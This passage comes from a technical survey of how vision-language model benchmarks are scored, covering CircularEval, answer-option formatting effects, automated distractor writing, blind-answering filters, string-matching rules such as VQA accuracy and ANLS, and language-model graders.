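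For MMBench, Liu and colleagues' remedy is CircularEval, which asks each question as many times as it has options and moves the options by one place each time. In their example, "How many apples are there in the image?" has the options 4, 3, 2 and 1. The right answer, 4, is option A on the first pass, then D, C and B. The model gets credit only if it is right on every pass. A model that guesses independently each time has a (1/4)<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 256, chance of getting credit, instead of 1 in 4 with a single pass. A model that always answers "A" is right on only one pass, so it fails the question.

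The method takes up to four times as much inference. A question takes all four passes if the model answers correctly each time, but testing can stop at the first mistake, so random guessing takes about 1.3 passes per question on average.

CircularEval lowered every model's score on MMBench's development set, though by very different amounts:

| Model | Single pass | CircularEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 85.1% | 74.3% |
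| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1% | 76.4% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini-Pro-V | 82.6% | 70.9% |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7% | 2.6% |

InternLM-XComposer2 went from third place to first. OpenFlamingo v2 had scored somewhat better than chance, but hardly any of its correct answers stayed correct when the answer options were rotated. *DatBench* reports the same pattern among its 27 models, with weak models falling from 20% to 30% on a single pass to nearly zero.

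These lower scores reflect occasional slips as well as gaps in knowledge. A model that is right 95% of the time on each pass, with independent slips, would get all four passes right on only 81% of the questions. CircularEval also doesn't correct for guessing based on plausibility. A model that always picks the option that sounds most plausible will pick it in any position, so reordering the options doesn't change its chance of being right.

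### Labels and punctuation

The formatting of the answer options can change which model scores highest, even when option order is controlled. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven VLMs on five datasets, writing the options in 48 equivalent formats. These combined four sets of labels (capitals, lowercase letters, numbers and Roman numerals), four ways of punctuating the label (colon, dot, closing bracket and double brackets) and three separators between options (line break, comma and semicolon). They used circular evaluation and turned off random sampling, so neither option order nor chance could explain the differences between formats.

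On A-OKVQA, a general-knowledge dataset, LLaVA-OV ranked second-lowest in one format and first in another, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points between them. One format had lowercase letters in double brackets on separate lines, and the other had capitals with dots, separated by commas. The researchers present this pair as the worst case. Rankings were steadier on other datasets. The same model ranked first on MMBench and V\*Bench in every format, although the order below it changed, and HRBench-4K had the most stable ranking of the five.

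One cause is the tokenizer, the software that cuts a prompt into chunks (tokens) from a fixed vocabulary before a language model processes it. Some tokenizers cut "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the separate token "A", which the model is supposed to output, never appears in its input. In formats with such fused tokens, average accuracy was 43.4 points lower for LLaVA-1.5, 30.6 for LLaVA-OV, 18.3 for Qwen2-VL and 5.0 for Phi-3.5, though Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better. Gemma-3, whose tokenizer never fused the labels, had the most consistent accuracy. Benchmark builders should check for fused tokens, since both MMMU and MMMU-Pro write their options with "(A)".

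Fusion is only part of the explanation. In tests of Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL on V\*Bench, letters worked better than numbers or Roman numerals even when each label was a single token. The names of Greek letters, which are unlikely exam labels, also beat numbers and numerals, so the advantage may not come simply from the models having seen more lettered options in training. Rosenthal and colleagues found that accuracy was higher with labels on which certain parts of the network focused more decisively. The correlation was 0.93, though it is based on only four or five sets of labels per dataset.

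Larger models were not always steadier. On V\*Bench, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL beat the 32-billion version in 7 of the 48 formats. A later revision of the study added two small models, GPT-5.2-mini, which scored from 67.6% to 71.8% across formats, and GPT-5.2-nano, which scored from 57.2% to 61.4%. GPT-5.2-mini scored higher in every format, but a four-point range would still matter at the top of a leaderboard. Piercy and colleagues found that replacing letters with digits changed Gemini 3.6 Flash's score by at most 1.3 points, but they didn't vary the punctuation.

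The researchers also tried picking the best format for each model on one small dataset and using that format on the others. This prevented the worst drops in score, adding more than 40 points for three of the models on A-OKVQA, but most other changes were small and some were negative. A benchmark's makers can at least publish the exact format, so that others don't compare scores obtained with different formats.

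### Writing the wrong options

Wrong options, or distractors, take a lot of work to write. They have to mislead a model that hasn't understood the image, yet be clearly wrong to someone who has. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) automated this work with AutoConverter, a system described in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*. They wanted to replace open questions after finding that string rules misjudged many answers and that a model grader's scores changed from one version of the grader to another.

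AutoConverter uses GPT-4o in several roles to write distractors (wrong options) for a question about an image, given the correct answer. Five proposers each write distractors based on one kind of mistake: misunderstanding a concept, misreading the image, faulty reasoning, mishandling data, or being misled by the question. A reviewer comments on each distractor, and the proposers revise them. A selector then picks the three hardest. For a geometry problem in which a circle's radius is 8.5, the system produced 17 (the diameter), 23 (from adding two sides of a triangle) and 9.5 (from dividing 17 by 2 incorrectly).

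A checker next rates its confidence, from 1 to 5, that the question has exactly one correct answer. If the rating is below 4, a refiner rewrites the distractors and the checker rates the question again, for up to three rounds. This step makes the questions easier. Four VLMs averaged 40.7% on MMMU questions with the full system and 37.8% without the refiner. Refinement also raised the checker's average rating from 4.28 to 4.69, so some of the lost difficulty had probably come from distractors that were also correct. The models averaged 41.8% with the original human-written distractors and 46.0% with distractors from a single plain request to GPT-4o.

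Zhang and colleagues converted 9,450 questions from 20 datasets, of which 12 had open questions and 8 were already multiple choice. Six PhD students then checked 2,400 of the results, covering every question with a rating below 5 and a random sample of the rest:

| Checker's rating | Questions | Checked by people | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 103 | 51% |
| 2 | 162 | 162 | 51% |
| 3 | 399 | 399 | 63% |
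| 4 | 635 | 635 | 84% |
| 5 | 8,151 | 1,101 | 95% |

The ratings help decide which questions people should check, but a low rating is weak evidence that any single question is flawed, since half of the questions with the lowest rating were fine. The students traced 59% of the errors to the original datasets' answers, so different distractors could not have fixed them.

The researchers removed the questions that the students had marked as wrong and released the remaining 9,018 as VMCBench. Nobody had checked 7,050 of these. If 5% of the unchecked questions are wrong, as in the sample, about 350 faulty questions remain, or 4% of the benchmark.

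### Answering without the image

Models can sometimes find the answer from clues in the question and options, without the image. Testers measure this with a blind test, which gives the model only the question and options. Benchmark makers have long used blind tests to filter out such questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the makers of MMStar excluded questions that language models could answer blind, then reviewed the rest by hand. The makers of MMMU-Pro began by removing the MMMU questions that text-only models got right.

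Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the images. To test whether such answers came from general knowledge or from patterns in the benchmark, they trained a text-only model on part of each of several benchmarks and tested it on the rest, rotating which part was held out. On MMMU, this training made almost no difference, which suggests that models answer its questions without images by using general knowledge. On CV-Bench, which builds its questions from templates, training raised the score from 47.3% to 60.3%. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books were the right answer 60 times out of 64, and a bookcase was never right in 42 questions. Benchmark builders can fix patterns like these by rebalancing the answers, but they need to replace questions that can be answered from general knowledge.

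Newer models still do well without the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The models kept at least 60% on every benchmark, including MMMU-Pro, so filtering questions with older models hadn't solved the problem. The researchers also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it beat the average radiologist and every leading VLM they compared it with.

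Such percentages include lucky guesses, which are as common without the images as with them. Piercy and colleagues' results for Gemini 3.6 Flash show how much these guesses matter. The last column gives the share of the model's above-chance score that remained without the video.

| Benchmark | Chance | Without video | With video | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 45% |
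| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 32% |
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 30% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 26% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 25% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 12% |

On average, the model kept about half of its raw accuracy but only 29% of its accuracy above chance. On Perception Test, it kept almost half of its raw score, but nearly all of what remained was due to chance.

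A filter that removes questions answerable without the image also has to allow for lucky guesses. If 27 models guess on a four-option question, the chance that at least one gets it right is 1 − 0.75<sup>27</sup>, or more than 99.9%, so discarding every question that any model answered correctly without the image would leave almost none. *MMGist* had five models answer each question eight times without the image. It removed yes/no questions with average accuracy above 80% and other questions with average accuracy above 50%, which eliminated 9,465 of its 23,250 questions. Before filtering, the models averaged 66.7% without the image on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU.

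The wording of the blind test also affects scores. Asadi and colleagues found that models scored lower when told there was no image and asked to guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. A filter that asks for guesses will therefore miss some questions that models can answer without the image.

Blind answering seems to distort scores more than rankings. MMGist removed questions that models could answer without the image, along with very easy and faulty ones. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but their order was nearly the same, with a Spearman's rho of 0.98. A few models dropped in the ranking, including GPT-5, from fifth to eighth, and Claude Haiku 4.5, from 18th to 22nd.

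### Repeatable scores for a narrower task

Multiple-choice scores are easy to reproduce, but scores for free answers depend on how strict the grader is. Piercy and colleagues removed the options from their six benchmarks and had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, grade the free answers. Rerunning the same grader changed accuracy very little, but switching graders changed it by up to 11.9 points.

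Multiple choice tests whether a model can recognize an answer, which is usually easier than producing one. When DatBench removed the options from AI2D, the average score of the models it tested fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. The weaker models lost the most, so the options had made the gap between weaker and stronger models look smaller than it was. Part of the drop may have other causes, since some questions are vague without their options and the model grader, Qwen3-30B, may have rejected good answers.

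Piercy and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the options from the effect of the grading. On EgoSchema, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% with options, while the graders accepted only 22.6% and 30.2% of its free answers. When another model matched each free answer to the nearest option, accuracy rose to 73.9%, so most of the gap came from strict grading. On LVBench, a test on long videos, matching gave 67.7%, compared with 84.1% with options. The matching model found no suitable option for 12.6% of those free answers, which accounts for some of the difference, but the options probably also helped Gemini answer.

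The question format can also change how models rank. Rosenthal and colleagues compared their models' rankings on multiple-choice questions with their rankings on open questions. Kendall's tau was highest on V\*Bench, at 0.67, and fell to 0.52 on HRBench-4K and 0.09 on A-OKVQA. The two methods ordered roughly five in six pairs of models the same way on V\*Bench, but little more than half on A-OKVQA, about what chance would give. The researchers caution that the open-ended scores came from a model grader they had not systematically validated on all the datasets, and that the grader was from the same family as some of the models tested. The low correlations therefore show that the methods disagree, but not which is more accurate.

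The right question format depends on the benchmark's purpose. Multiple choice suits tracking versions of one model over time, because the grading stays fixed. It is less useful for predicting how well a model will answer users, who rarely supply the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites an analysis in which only 7.2% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations resembled multiple-choice questions.

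Showing the options late keeps some advantages of both formats, because a program can still grade the answer and the model can't use the options to decide what to look for. Piercy and colleagues tested this with three AI agents that search a video in several steps before answering. The agents saw the options only after they had finished searching. Their scores came within 3.4 points of ordinary multiple choice for every agent and benchmark, so the options had helped mainly with the final choice and much less with the search. A model can still pick the most plausible-sounding option at the end, so late options don't replace a blind test.

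## Short free answers: string rules and text-only model graders

Without answer options, a model has to write its own answer, and "Air France" may again fail to match "Airfrance". Many benchmarks limit this problem by asking for a word or short phrase, which a string rule or a text-only grader can compare with the key.

### String rules

The simplest rule, exact match, gives one point if the reply and the reference are identical and none otherwise. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, that dataset's official code puts everything in lowercase, turns number words into digits, drops "a", "an" and "the", adds missing apostrophes and replaces most other punctuation with spaces. After this cleanup, "The two dogs." matches "2 dogs", but "Two sinks" doesn't match "2".

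VQA accuracy extends exact match to ten references. In its short form, an answer earns a third of a point for every annotator who gave it, up to one point. TextVQA uses the same rule, according to *Multimodal grid features and cell pointers for Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2020). The official code does something slightly different. An annotator's own answer has only nine others to agree with, so to treat models and people alike, the code leaves out each of the ten references in turn, scores the model against the other nine and averages the ten results. If *k* references match the model's answer, *k* of the ten rounds leave out a match and 10 − *k* leave out something else:

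VQA accuracy = [*k* × min((*k* − 1)/3, 1) + (10 − *k*) × min(*k*/3, 1)] / 10.

- One match earns (1 × 0 + 9 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.3.
- Two matches earn (2 × 1/3 + 8 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.6.
- Three matches earn (3 × 2/3 + 7 × 1) / 10 = 0.9.
- Four or more matches earn 1.

Full marks therefore take four matching annotators under the official code, compared with three under the short form.

Copies of the code can differ in ways that change scores. Qwen-VL's *vqa_eval.py* always cleans the model's answer, but cleans the references only when they aren't all identical. If all ten references read "two", they stay unchanged, but a model's "two" becomes "2" and scores zero. Builders who reuse this version can avoid this by storing the references in their cleaned form.

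Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, introduced a more forgiving rule for their ST-VQA dataset, because a model could understand a question and still misread a letter or two. Average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS) starts from the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Dividing this number by the length of the longer string gives the normalized distance *NL*, and the score for a question is

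*s* = 1 − *NL* if *NL* is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

Turning "air france" into "airfrance" takes one deletion. The longer string has ten characters, so *NL* is 0.1 and the answer scores 0.9. If a question has several reference answers, the best score counts. Biten and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.5 because they reasoned that a model that gets half the characters wrong has picked the wrong text. *InfographicVQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions about infographics, adopted the same rule.

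ANLS gives high scores to answers with small errors, even when those errors matter. If a price tag reads "$11.98", the answer "$11.99" scores 0.83. Correct answers written as full sentences can score poorly, because an answer that contains the whole reference gets zero if it is at least twice as long as the reference.

OCRBench, a test of text recognition, uses a rule that works better for full-sentence answers. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the rule as marking an answer correct if it contains a reference answer anywhere. This substring rule also accepts "142" when the key has "42". The table shows what four answers would earn if the only reference were "Airfrance" and the rule ignored capitalization.

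| Answer | Exact match | ANLS | Substring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfrance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Air France | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The airline is Airfrance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Airfrance or Lufthansa | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Charts need some tolerance for numbers, because people and models have to estimate the height of a bar. ChartQA, a widely used chart benchmark, accepts a number if

|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.05,

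and requires an exact match for everything else. For small whole numbers, the margin makes no difference. If the reference is 19, only 19 will do, while a reference of 20 also admits 19 and 21. For years, the margin is far too wide. *EvoChart* (2024) points out that 1995 passes for 2008, and in fact any year from 1908 to 2108 would. A reference of zero makes the fraction undefined, so it needs a rule of its own.

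EvoChart labels each question "strict" or "flex" and allows the 5% margin only where the reader has to estimate a value. *ChartQAPro* (2025) keeps the 5% margin for most numbers, requires an exact match for years and scores text by ANLS. Testers can also write such rules into a model grader's instructions, as in *SketchVL* (2026). Its text-only grader, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, applies nearly the same rules to ChartQAPro answers but judges text by its meaning. It also has to convert units and calculate the relative error itself, although a program would do the division more dependably. ChartQAPro scores from the two methods aren't strictly comparable.

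### Comparing meanings instead of strings

Mañas and colleagues measured how often VQA accuracy gives wrong scores and tested a text-only grader, LAVE (LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation), as a replacement. They collected about 22,100 answers from BLIP-2, PromptCap and two fine-tuned versions of BLIP, all VLMs from 2022 and 2023. The questions came from VQA v2, OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, and VG-QA, which has only one reference per question. Five crowd raters judged each answer, with an agreement alpha of 0.62. An answer's human score was 1 if at least four raters accepted it, 0.5 if two or three did, and 0 otherwise.

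In 3,601 cases (16.3%), at least four raters accepted an answer that VQA accuracy had scored below 0.5. In only 379 cases (1.7%), the raters rejected an answer with a score above 0.5. The rule therefore scored answers too low almost ten times as often as too high.

Better text cleaning would recover few of the lost answers. Among the 400 cases the researchers sorted by hand, only 5.75% involved word endings, spacing or formatting, such as "rectangle" for "rectangular". Another 5% gave a broader or narrower category than the references, such as "vegetables" where the key had "carrots". In 2%, the question could refer to several objects, and in 3.75% the model answered "unknown" and the raters agreed. A fixed rule would need a longer list of references to handle most of the larger groups described earlier, such as synonyms and questions with several valid answers.

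LAVE's prompt contains a task description and eight worked examples, followed by the question, the references and the answer to be rated. Yes/no questions have their own set of examples. The grader writes a short justification and then a rating, where 1 means incorrect, 2 ambiguous or incomplete, and 3 correct. In one worked example, the references for the number of people in a picture are two, three and four, and the answer "a few" gets a 2. LAVE converts a rating *r* to a score of (*r* − 1)/2. To reduce noise, it drops a reference if the number of annotators who gave it is less than a quarter of the number who gave the most common one.

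The researchers tried three language models as graders and compared each with string rules. The table gives rank correlations (Spearman's rho) with the human scores. The edit-distance version of VQA accuracy gives credit for near matches, much as ANLS does.

| Method | All answers | BLIP-2 on VG-QA | Fine-tuned BLIP on VQA v2 | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA accuracy | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
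| VQA accuracy with edit distance | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| LAVE with Flan-T5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| LAVE with GPT-3.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

GPT-3.5 raised the overall correlation from 0.60 to 0.69. Edit distance alone, which needs no language model, achieved about two fifths of that gain. LAVE helped most on VG-QA, where many good answers don't match the single reference answer. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, had an overall correlation of only 0.31. Such measures can rate "the man on the left" and "the man on the right" as nearly the same.

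VQA accuracy matched or slightly beat LAVE on the fine-tuned BLIP models' answers to VQA v2 and OK-VQA. BLIP was wrong more often than the other models, with an average human score of 0.53 compared with 0.76 for BLIP-2 and PromptCap. An exact rule is good at rejecting wrong answers, but language-model graders accept some of them. GPT-3.5, for example, accepted "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" A lenient grader therefore has less of an advantage when more of the answers are wrong.

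The older string rule, VQA accuracy, also did better on yes/no questions. In 38% of them, the references included both "yes" and "no", which gave the model grader contradictory evidence, while VQA accuracy counted the votes. Model graders could also be too generous with replies other than "yes" or "no". A language model may accept "tile" as a sensible answer to "Is the floor made of wood?", though the raters marked it wrong. Mañas and colleagues added to the prompt that only "yes" or "no" was acceptable, but this helped only slightly, and only with GPT-3.5. A builder can keep the string rule for yes/no questions and use a model grader for the rest.

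The prompt also affected how well Flan-T5 agreed with people. On a separate set of about 4,000 answers, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.67 to 0.59 when the prompt had one worked example instead of eight. Leaving out the justification lowered the average correlation only to 0.66, but the correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.59 for BLIP-2's answers on VQA v2 and rose slightly on VG-QA. The researchers suggest that reasoning step by step helps when a question has ten conflicting reference answers and isn't needed when there is only one.

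Newer graders agree with people more closely. *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs on photographs of places and people well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine. Two native speakers and a text-only grader, Llama 3.3 70B, judged each answer. The grader's verdicts correlated with the human ones at 0.81, compared with 0.41 for chrF, a measure of shared character sequences.

Even that grader often rejected correct answers. For the Slovak questions in Slovak, people accepted about 13 of every 100 answers, and the grader rejected about 4 of those 13. It still agreed with people on 95% of all answers, because most were wrong and easy to reject. The grader also tended to misjudge answers to the same questions whichever model had answered, so testing more models would not average out these errors. These questions included ones about the singer Karel Gott and the football club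 Baník Ostrava.

### How many rejected answers were right

The audit by Ye and colleagues, in which DeepSeek-Chat judged about 37,000 rejected answers, covers newer models. The four open-weight models had 7 to 12 billion parameters and answered more than 41,000 questions, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered samples of 200 or 500 questions per benchmark. Every model was instructed to answer with "a single word or phrase".

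People checked 570 of these answers and agreed with 97.6% of the grader's acceptances. This precision ranged from 95.1% to 100% across types of answer. The grader had accepted 95.5% of the answers that people considered right. Overall, DeepSeek-Chat accepted 31.5% of the rejected answers, and the second grader, from Moonshot, accepted 33.7%.

The table shows the range of results for the four open-weight models and their average gain in score.

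| Benchmark | Questions | Share of rejected answers that the grader accepted | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA (text in photographs) | 26,074 | 28.5–47.7% | 9.2 points |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 5,000 | 21.2–32.2% | 4.9 points |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 5,349 | 18.9–46.1% | 2.4 points |
| InfographicVQA | 2,801 | 7.2–9.2% | 2.5 points |
| ChartQA, questions by people | 1,250 | 6.6–14.1% | 2.8 points |
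| ChartQA, questions by machine | 1,250 | 0.0–4.1% | 0.2 points |

Even when a large share of a model's errors are false, correcting them may not change its score much. Qwen2.5-VL had 46.1% of its DocVQA errors overturned but gained only 2.9 points, because it had few errors. The share matters more to developers who study a model's mistakes to decide what to improve. With strong models, most of the supposed mistakes can be false. On the DocVQA sample, the rule rejected nine of GPT-5.4's 200 answers, and the grader accepted seven of them.

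The ST-VQA figures probably overstate how much that benchmark's own rule, ANLS, undercounts correct answers. Ye and colleagues appear to have scored ST-VQA by exact match instead. They name ANLS only for DocVQA and InfographicVQA, and say their official scores use either each dataset's own rule or a standard one for the project. The audit also counted "Air France" as wrong, though ANLS would have given it 0.9. ANLS would have recovered part of the 9.2 points, but not for answers wrapped in long sentences.

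Most of the audit's ST-VQA questions must also come from the training set, since Biten and colleagues put only 4,163 questions in the test set. A model trained on the dataset may have learned how its references are worded. If so, new questions would produce more false errors. Some answers may also have failed because a reference was missing from the stored list, rather than because the rule was too strict. Ye and colleagues restored missing references in 17,643 of 159,696 stored rows, but kept the restored scores separate from the official ones.

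The type of answer made a difference as well. Ye and colleagues sorted most questions into four types:

| Type of answer | Example of a reference | Example of a longer or reworded answer | Share of rejected answers that the grader accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several items | Austria, Chile | Austria and Chile | 39.2% |
| Text read from the image | SEPTRA | SEPTRA Suspension | 36.4% |
| Code or identifier | C-5 | The women's gym is located in C-5. | 21.4% |
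| Number, date or yes/no | 2014 | A sentence giving 2014 and the percentage for that year | 21.1% |

This helps explain why the machine-written ChartQA questions had so few false errors, since 86% of them ask for a number, a date or a yes or no. But the four types are only a rough guide, and almost half of the ST-VQA questions fit none of them. The types also explained only 2.4% of the variation in whether the grader accepted a rejected answer, less than a division into numbers and text (3.3%) or the name of the benchmark (5.0%). A builder can't predict the undercount from the mix of answer types and will have to measure it.

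### Changing the prompt or repairing the match

Ye and colleagues reworded the instructions in five ways and changed the surrounding format in two more, always asking for a short answer. They report that such harmless changes can flip 6% to 23% of outcomes from right to wrong or the reverse. Individual results varied more widely, with InternVL3 averaging 1.8% on the machine-written ChartQA questions and Gemma3 averaging 29.4% on InfographicVQA.

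Flips between right and wrong affect a model's average score less when they cancel out. On ST-VQA, 2.9% of InternVL3's outcomes flipped, but its average score changed by only 0.3 points. On DocVQA, 20.4% of Gemma3's outcomes flipped and its score dropped by 16.8 points, so nearly all the flips went from right to wrong.

The most extreme case was Qwen2.5-VL on TextVQA. The model scored 25.8% with the instruction "Provide a brief, exact answer" and 86.8% with "Reply with only the short exact answer". Ye and colleagues attribute the low score to longer replies. Other flips may be real changes in the answer, since a new prompt can change a model's conclusion as well as its wording. The flip rates therefore measure the overall instability of the scores, only part of which comes from the string rules.

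The researchers also tried to recover good answers without a model grader. One program stripped extra words from the models' outputs, for example reducing "Wednesday, May 3, 2006 at 9:00 a.m." to "May 3, 2006". Another left the outputs unchanged and added equivalent forms of the reference answers. The researchers ran the programs on 166,731 answers from the open-weight models.

| Repair | Gain in accuracy | Correct verdicts that the repair broke |
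|---|---|---|
| Shortening the outputs | 0.26 points | 31 |
| Adding forms of the references | 1.06 points | 0 |
| Both | 1.34 points | 4 |

Adding alternative forms of the reference answers helped about four times as much as trimming the outputs, so a builder who can do only one should expand the answer key. Doing both helped most on ChartQA's human-written questions (a gain of 2.14 points) and ST-VQA (1.71 points). Among answer types, lists gained most, at 3.61 points. The run took about 45 seconds on an 80-core machine.

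Even so, the combined repair recovered only 17.4% of the answers that the text-only grader marked as wrongly rejected. Most of the rest used paraphrases or other names for the same thing, which fixed rules handle poorly. The repair is still worth running before a model grader because it is nearly free and gives the same result every time.

### When the ranking survives

Ye and colleagues' corrections changed the order of their four open-weight models only on TextVQA, as described earlier, and on DocVQA, where two adjacent models swapped places. Zhang and colleagues, who developed AutoConverter, found far greater disruption on VQA v2. They scored 12 VLMs with the official code and then checked by hand GPT-4o's answers that hadn't received full marks.

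The official code gave GPT-4o 32%, and the human corrections raised this to 88%. The code had rejected answers such as "On his chin" for "chin", "Two sinks" for "2" and "Streetlights" for "street lights". The size of the correction is uncertain, because the paper also attributes about 66% of GPT-4o's errors to the scoring, which would raise 32% to only about 77%. On either figure, the rule lowered GPT-4o's score by at least 45 points.

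Zhang and colleagues ranked all 12 models using GPT-4o as a grader, which compared the models' answers with the references. Its agreement with human judgments was 0.95. The Spearman correlation between the string rule's ranking and the grader's was only 0.09 on VQA v2, 0.19 on OK-VQA and 0.00 on VizWiz. When the researchers turned the same datasets into multiple-choice questions, the correlations with the grader's ranking rose to 0.85, 0.71 and 0.97, so the string rule was the likely cause of the mismatch.

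Ye and colleagues' open-weight models kept their order on ST-VQA because the rule lowered all four scores by a similar number of points. The losses may have varied far more on VQA v2. If GPT-4o's true accuracy was 88%, the rule lowered its score by 56 points, to 32%. A weaker model with a true accuracy of 75% that lost only 10 points would have scored 65%, far ahead of GPT-4o.

Prompts probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Ye and colleagues told their models to use a single word or phrase. Zhang and colleagues asked theirs to "try" to use short words or phrases "if possible", which allows answers like "On his chin". Qwen2.5-VL had the highest official TextVQA score of the four open-weight models, at 84.3%, but one instruction brought it down to 25.8%, which would probably have put it last. The seven prompt changes moved Gemma3's and InternVL3's TextVQA scores by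 less than three points on average.

Exact matching marks a correct answer wrong if it has even one extra word, so the ranking partly reflects how closely each model keeps to the annotators' terse style. Ten reference answers help little, because if all ten annotators were answering in one or two words, probably none of them wrote "On his chin".

The choice of models may also have contributed. Ye and colleagues ranked four open-weight models of similar size, while Zhang and colleagues' 12 models included commercial assistants, which tend to write fuller answers unless told otherwise. Models trained on VQA-style data would more readily give one-word replies. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 9.4 and 8.0 points on ST-VQA when given the strict prompt, about as much as the open-weight models. This suggests that the prompt mattered more, though neither team varied the prompt and the set of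 models separately.

The stable rankings are also limited evidence, because they cover only four models and some of the gaps between them were wide. A tester who relies on a string rule should use one strict prompt for all models, publish it, and compare the average length of the models' answers. A model that writes much longer answers than the others will probably get a score that is too low.

### Errors that only the image reveals

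A text-only grader can't tell when a reference answer is wrong, so it will accept any answer that repeats the annotator's mistake. Ye and colleagues describe their grader as a test of whether an answer is acceptable in meaning, which is different from whether the model saw the image correctly.

Missing reference answers are harder to notice than wrong ones. Suppose a photograph shows a red car and a blue car, the question is "What color is the car?" and the only reference answer is "red". "Blue" is also correct, but a text-only grader can only compare it with "red" and will normally mark it wrong. A more capable language model wouldn't help, because the prompt would still lack the necessary information.

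To estimate how often this matters, Mañas and colleagues checked whether they could judge 100 answers from the references alone. They needed the image for 12 and found it helpful for another 11. In these cases, the annotators had missed valid answers. With such a small sample, the standard error on the 12% is about 3 percentage points. The share should also be lower on benchmarks where the answer is printed in the image and higher on those with open questions about what people are doing.

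Adding a human-written image caption to LAVE's prompt made little difference. Flan-T5's overall correlation with human judgments stayed at 0.67. It rose by 0.01 or 0.02 on VG-QA, where the single reference answer gives the grader less information. A general caption often omits the detail needed to answer the question, such as the color of a second car.

Making the grader more lenient doesn't solve the problem either. It would accept "blue" for the second car, but it would also accept "blue" if both cars were red, because the text alone doesn't show whether an answer missing from the key is true or just a plausible guess.

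## Long answers: setting up a model grader

A question such as "Can you explain this meme?" takes several sentences to answer, and two good answers may have few words in common. A wrong answer can also match the reference answer almost word for word, for example by copying its description of a photo of a fruit table but changing "strawberries" to "raspberries". Word matching therefore rejects good long answers and accepts bad ones, so most builders use a model grader instead. They then have to decide whether it scores one answer or compares two, what instructions it gets, and whether it sees the image.

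### MM-Vet's prompt

An early example is *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), whose 218 questions combine skills such as reading signs, judging positions and doing arithmetic. Some answers are a single word and others are long explanations. To score them all with one procedure, *MM-Vet* gives GPT-4 the question, the reference and the model's answer, without the image, and GPT-4 returns a score from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. In a reference, AND between elements means that a full score requires all of them, and OR means that any one is enough.

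The prompt illustrates partial correctness with seven worked examples rather than defining it. Five of them ask for x in an equation whose solutions are −1 and −5. The answer "x = 3" scores 0.0, "x = −1" and "x = −5 or 5" each score 0.5, and giving both correct values scores 1.0. The other two explain a meme about the misleading names of Iceland and Greenland. An explanation that covers the names but leaves out the joke about trust issues scores 0.4.

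Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with human scores on 138 questions that had objective answers, all answered by one system. The average gap was 0.042, compared with 0.273 for keyword matching. Without the worked examples, GPT-4's gap rose to 0.063. The most useful example was the incomplete meme explanation, which narrowed the gap from 0.052 to 0.042.

The same prompt worked much worse with other graders. The average gap was 0.137 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.178 for GPT-3.5 and 0.316 for LLaMA-2-70B, which did worse than keyword matching. A builder who reuses a prompt with a different grader therefore has to test it again.

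The researchers also report that adding other graders to GPT-4 widened the gap, for example to 0.090 with Claude 3 Opus. That figure is the average of the two graders' separate gaps, and the same holds for every combination they list. If they averaged the scores, the results could match these averages only if the graders never erred in opposite directions on the same question. They may have averaged the gaps instead, in which case the test can't show whether a panel of graders helps.

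MM-Vet grades each answer five times because scores can still vary at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove random variation. Its successor, *MM-Vet v2* (2024), also grades each answer five times for this reason.

### Criteria for each question

With a general 0-to-1 scale, the grader has to decide how much to deduct for a missing detail. In *KOFFVQA* (Kim and Jung, 2025), the question writers make that decision. Each of the benchmark's 275 Korean questions comes with a list of what the answer should contain and the points for each item, up to a total of 10. A question with only one right answer has a single criterion worth 10 points. If the answer has several parts, the harder part usually earns more, unless it is a minor detail. When an answer can be more or less precise, the writer sets a different score for each level of precision.

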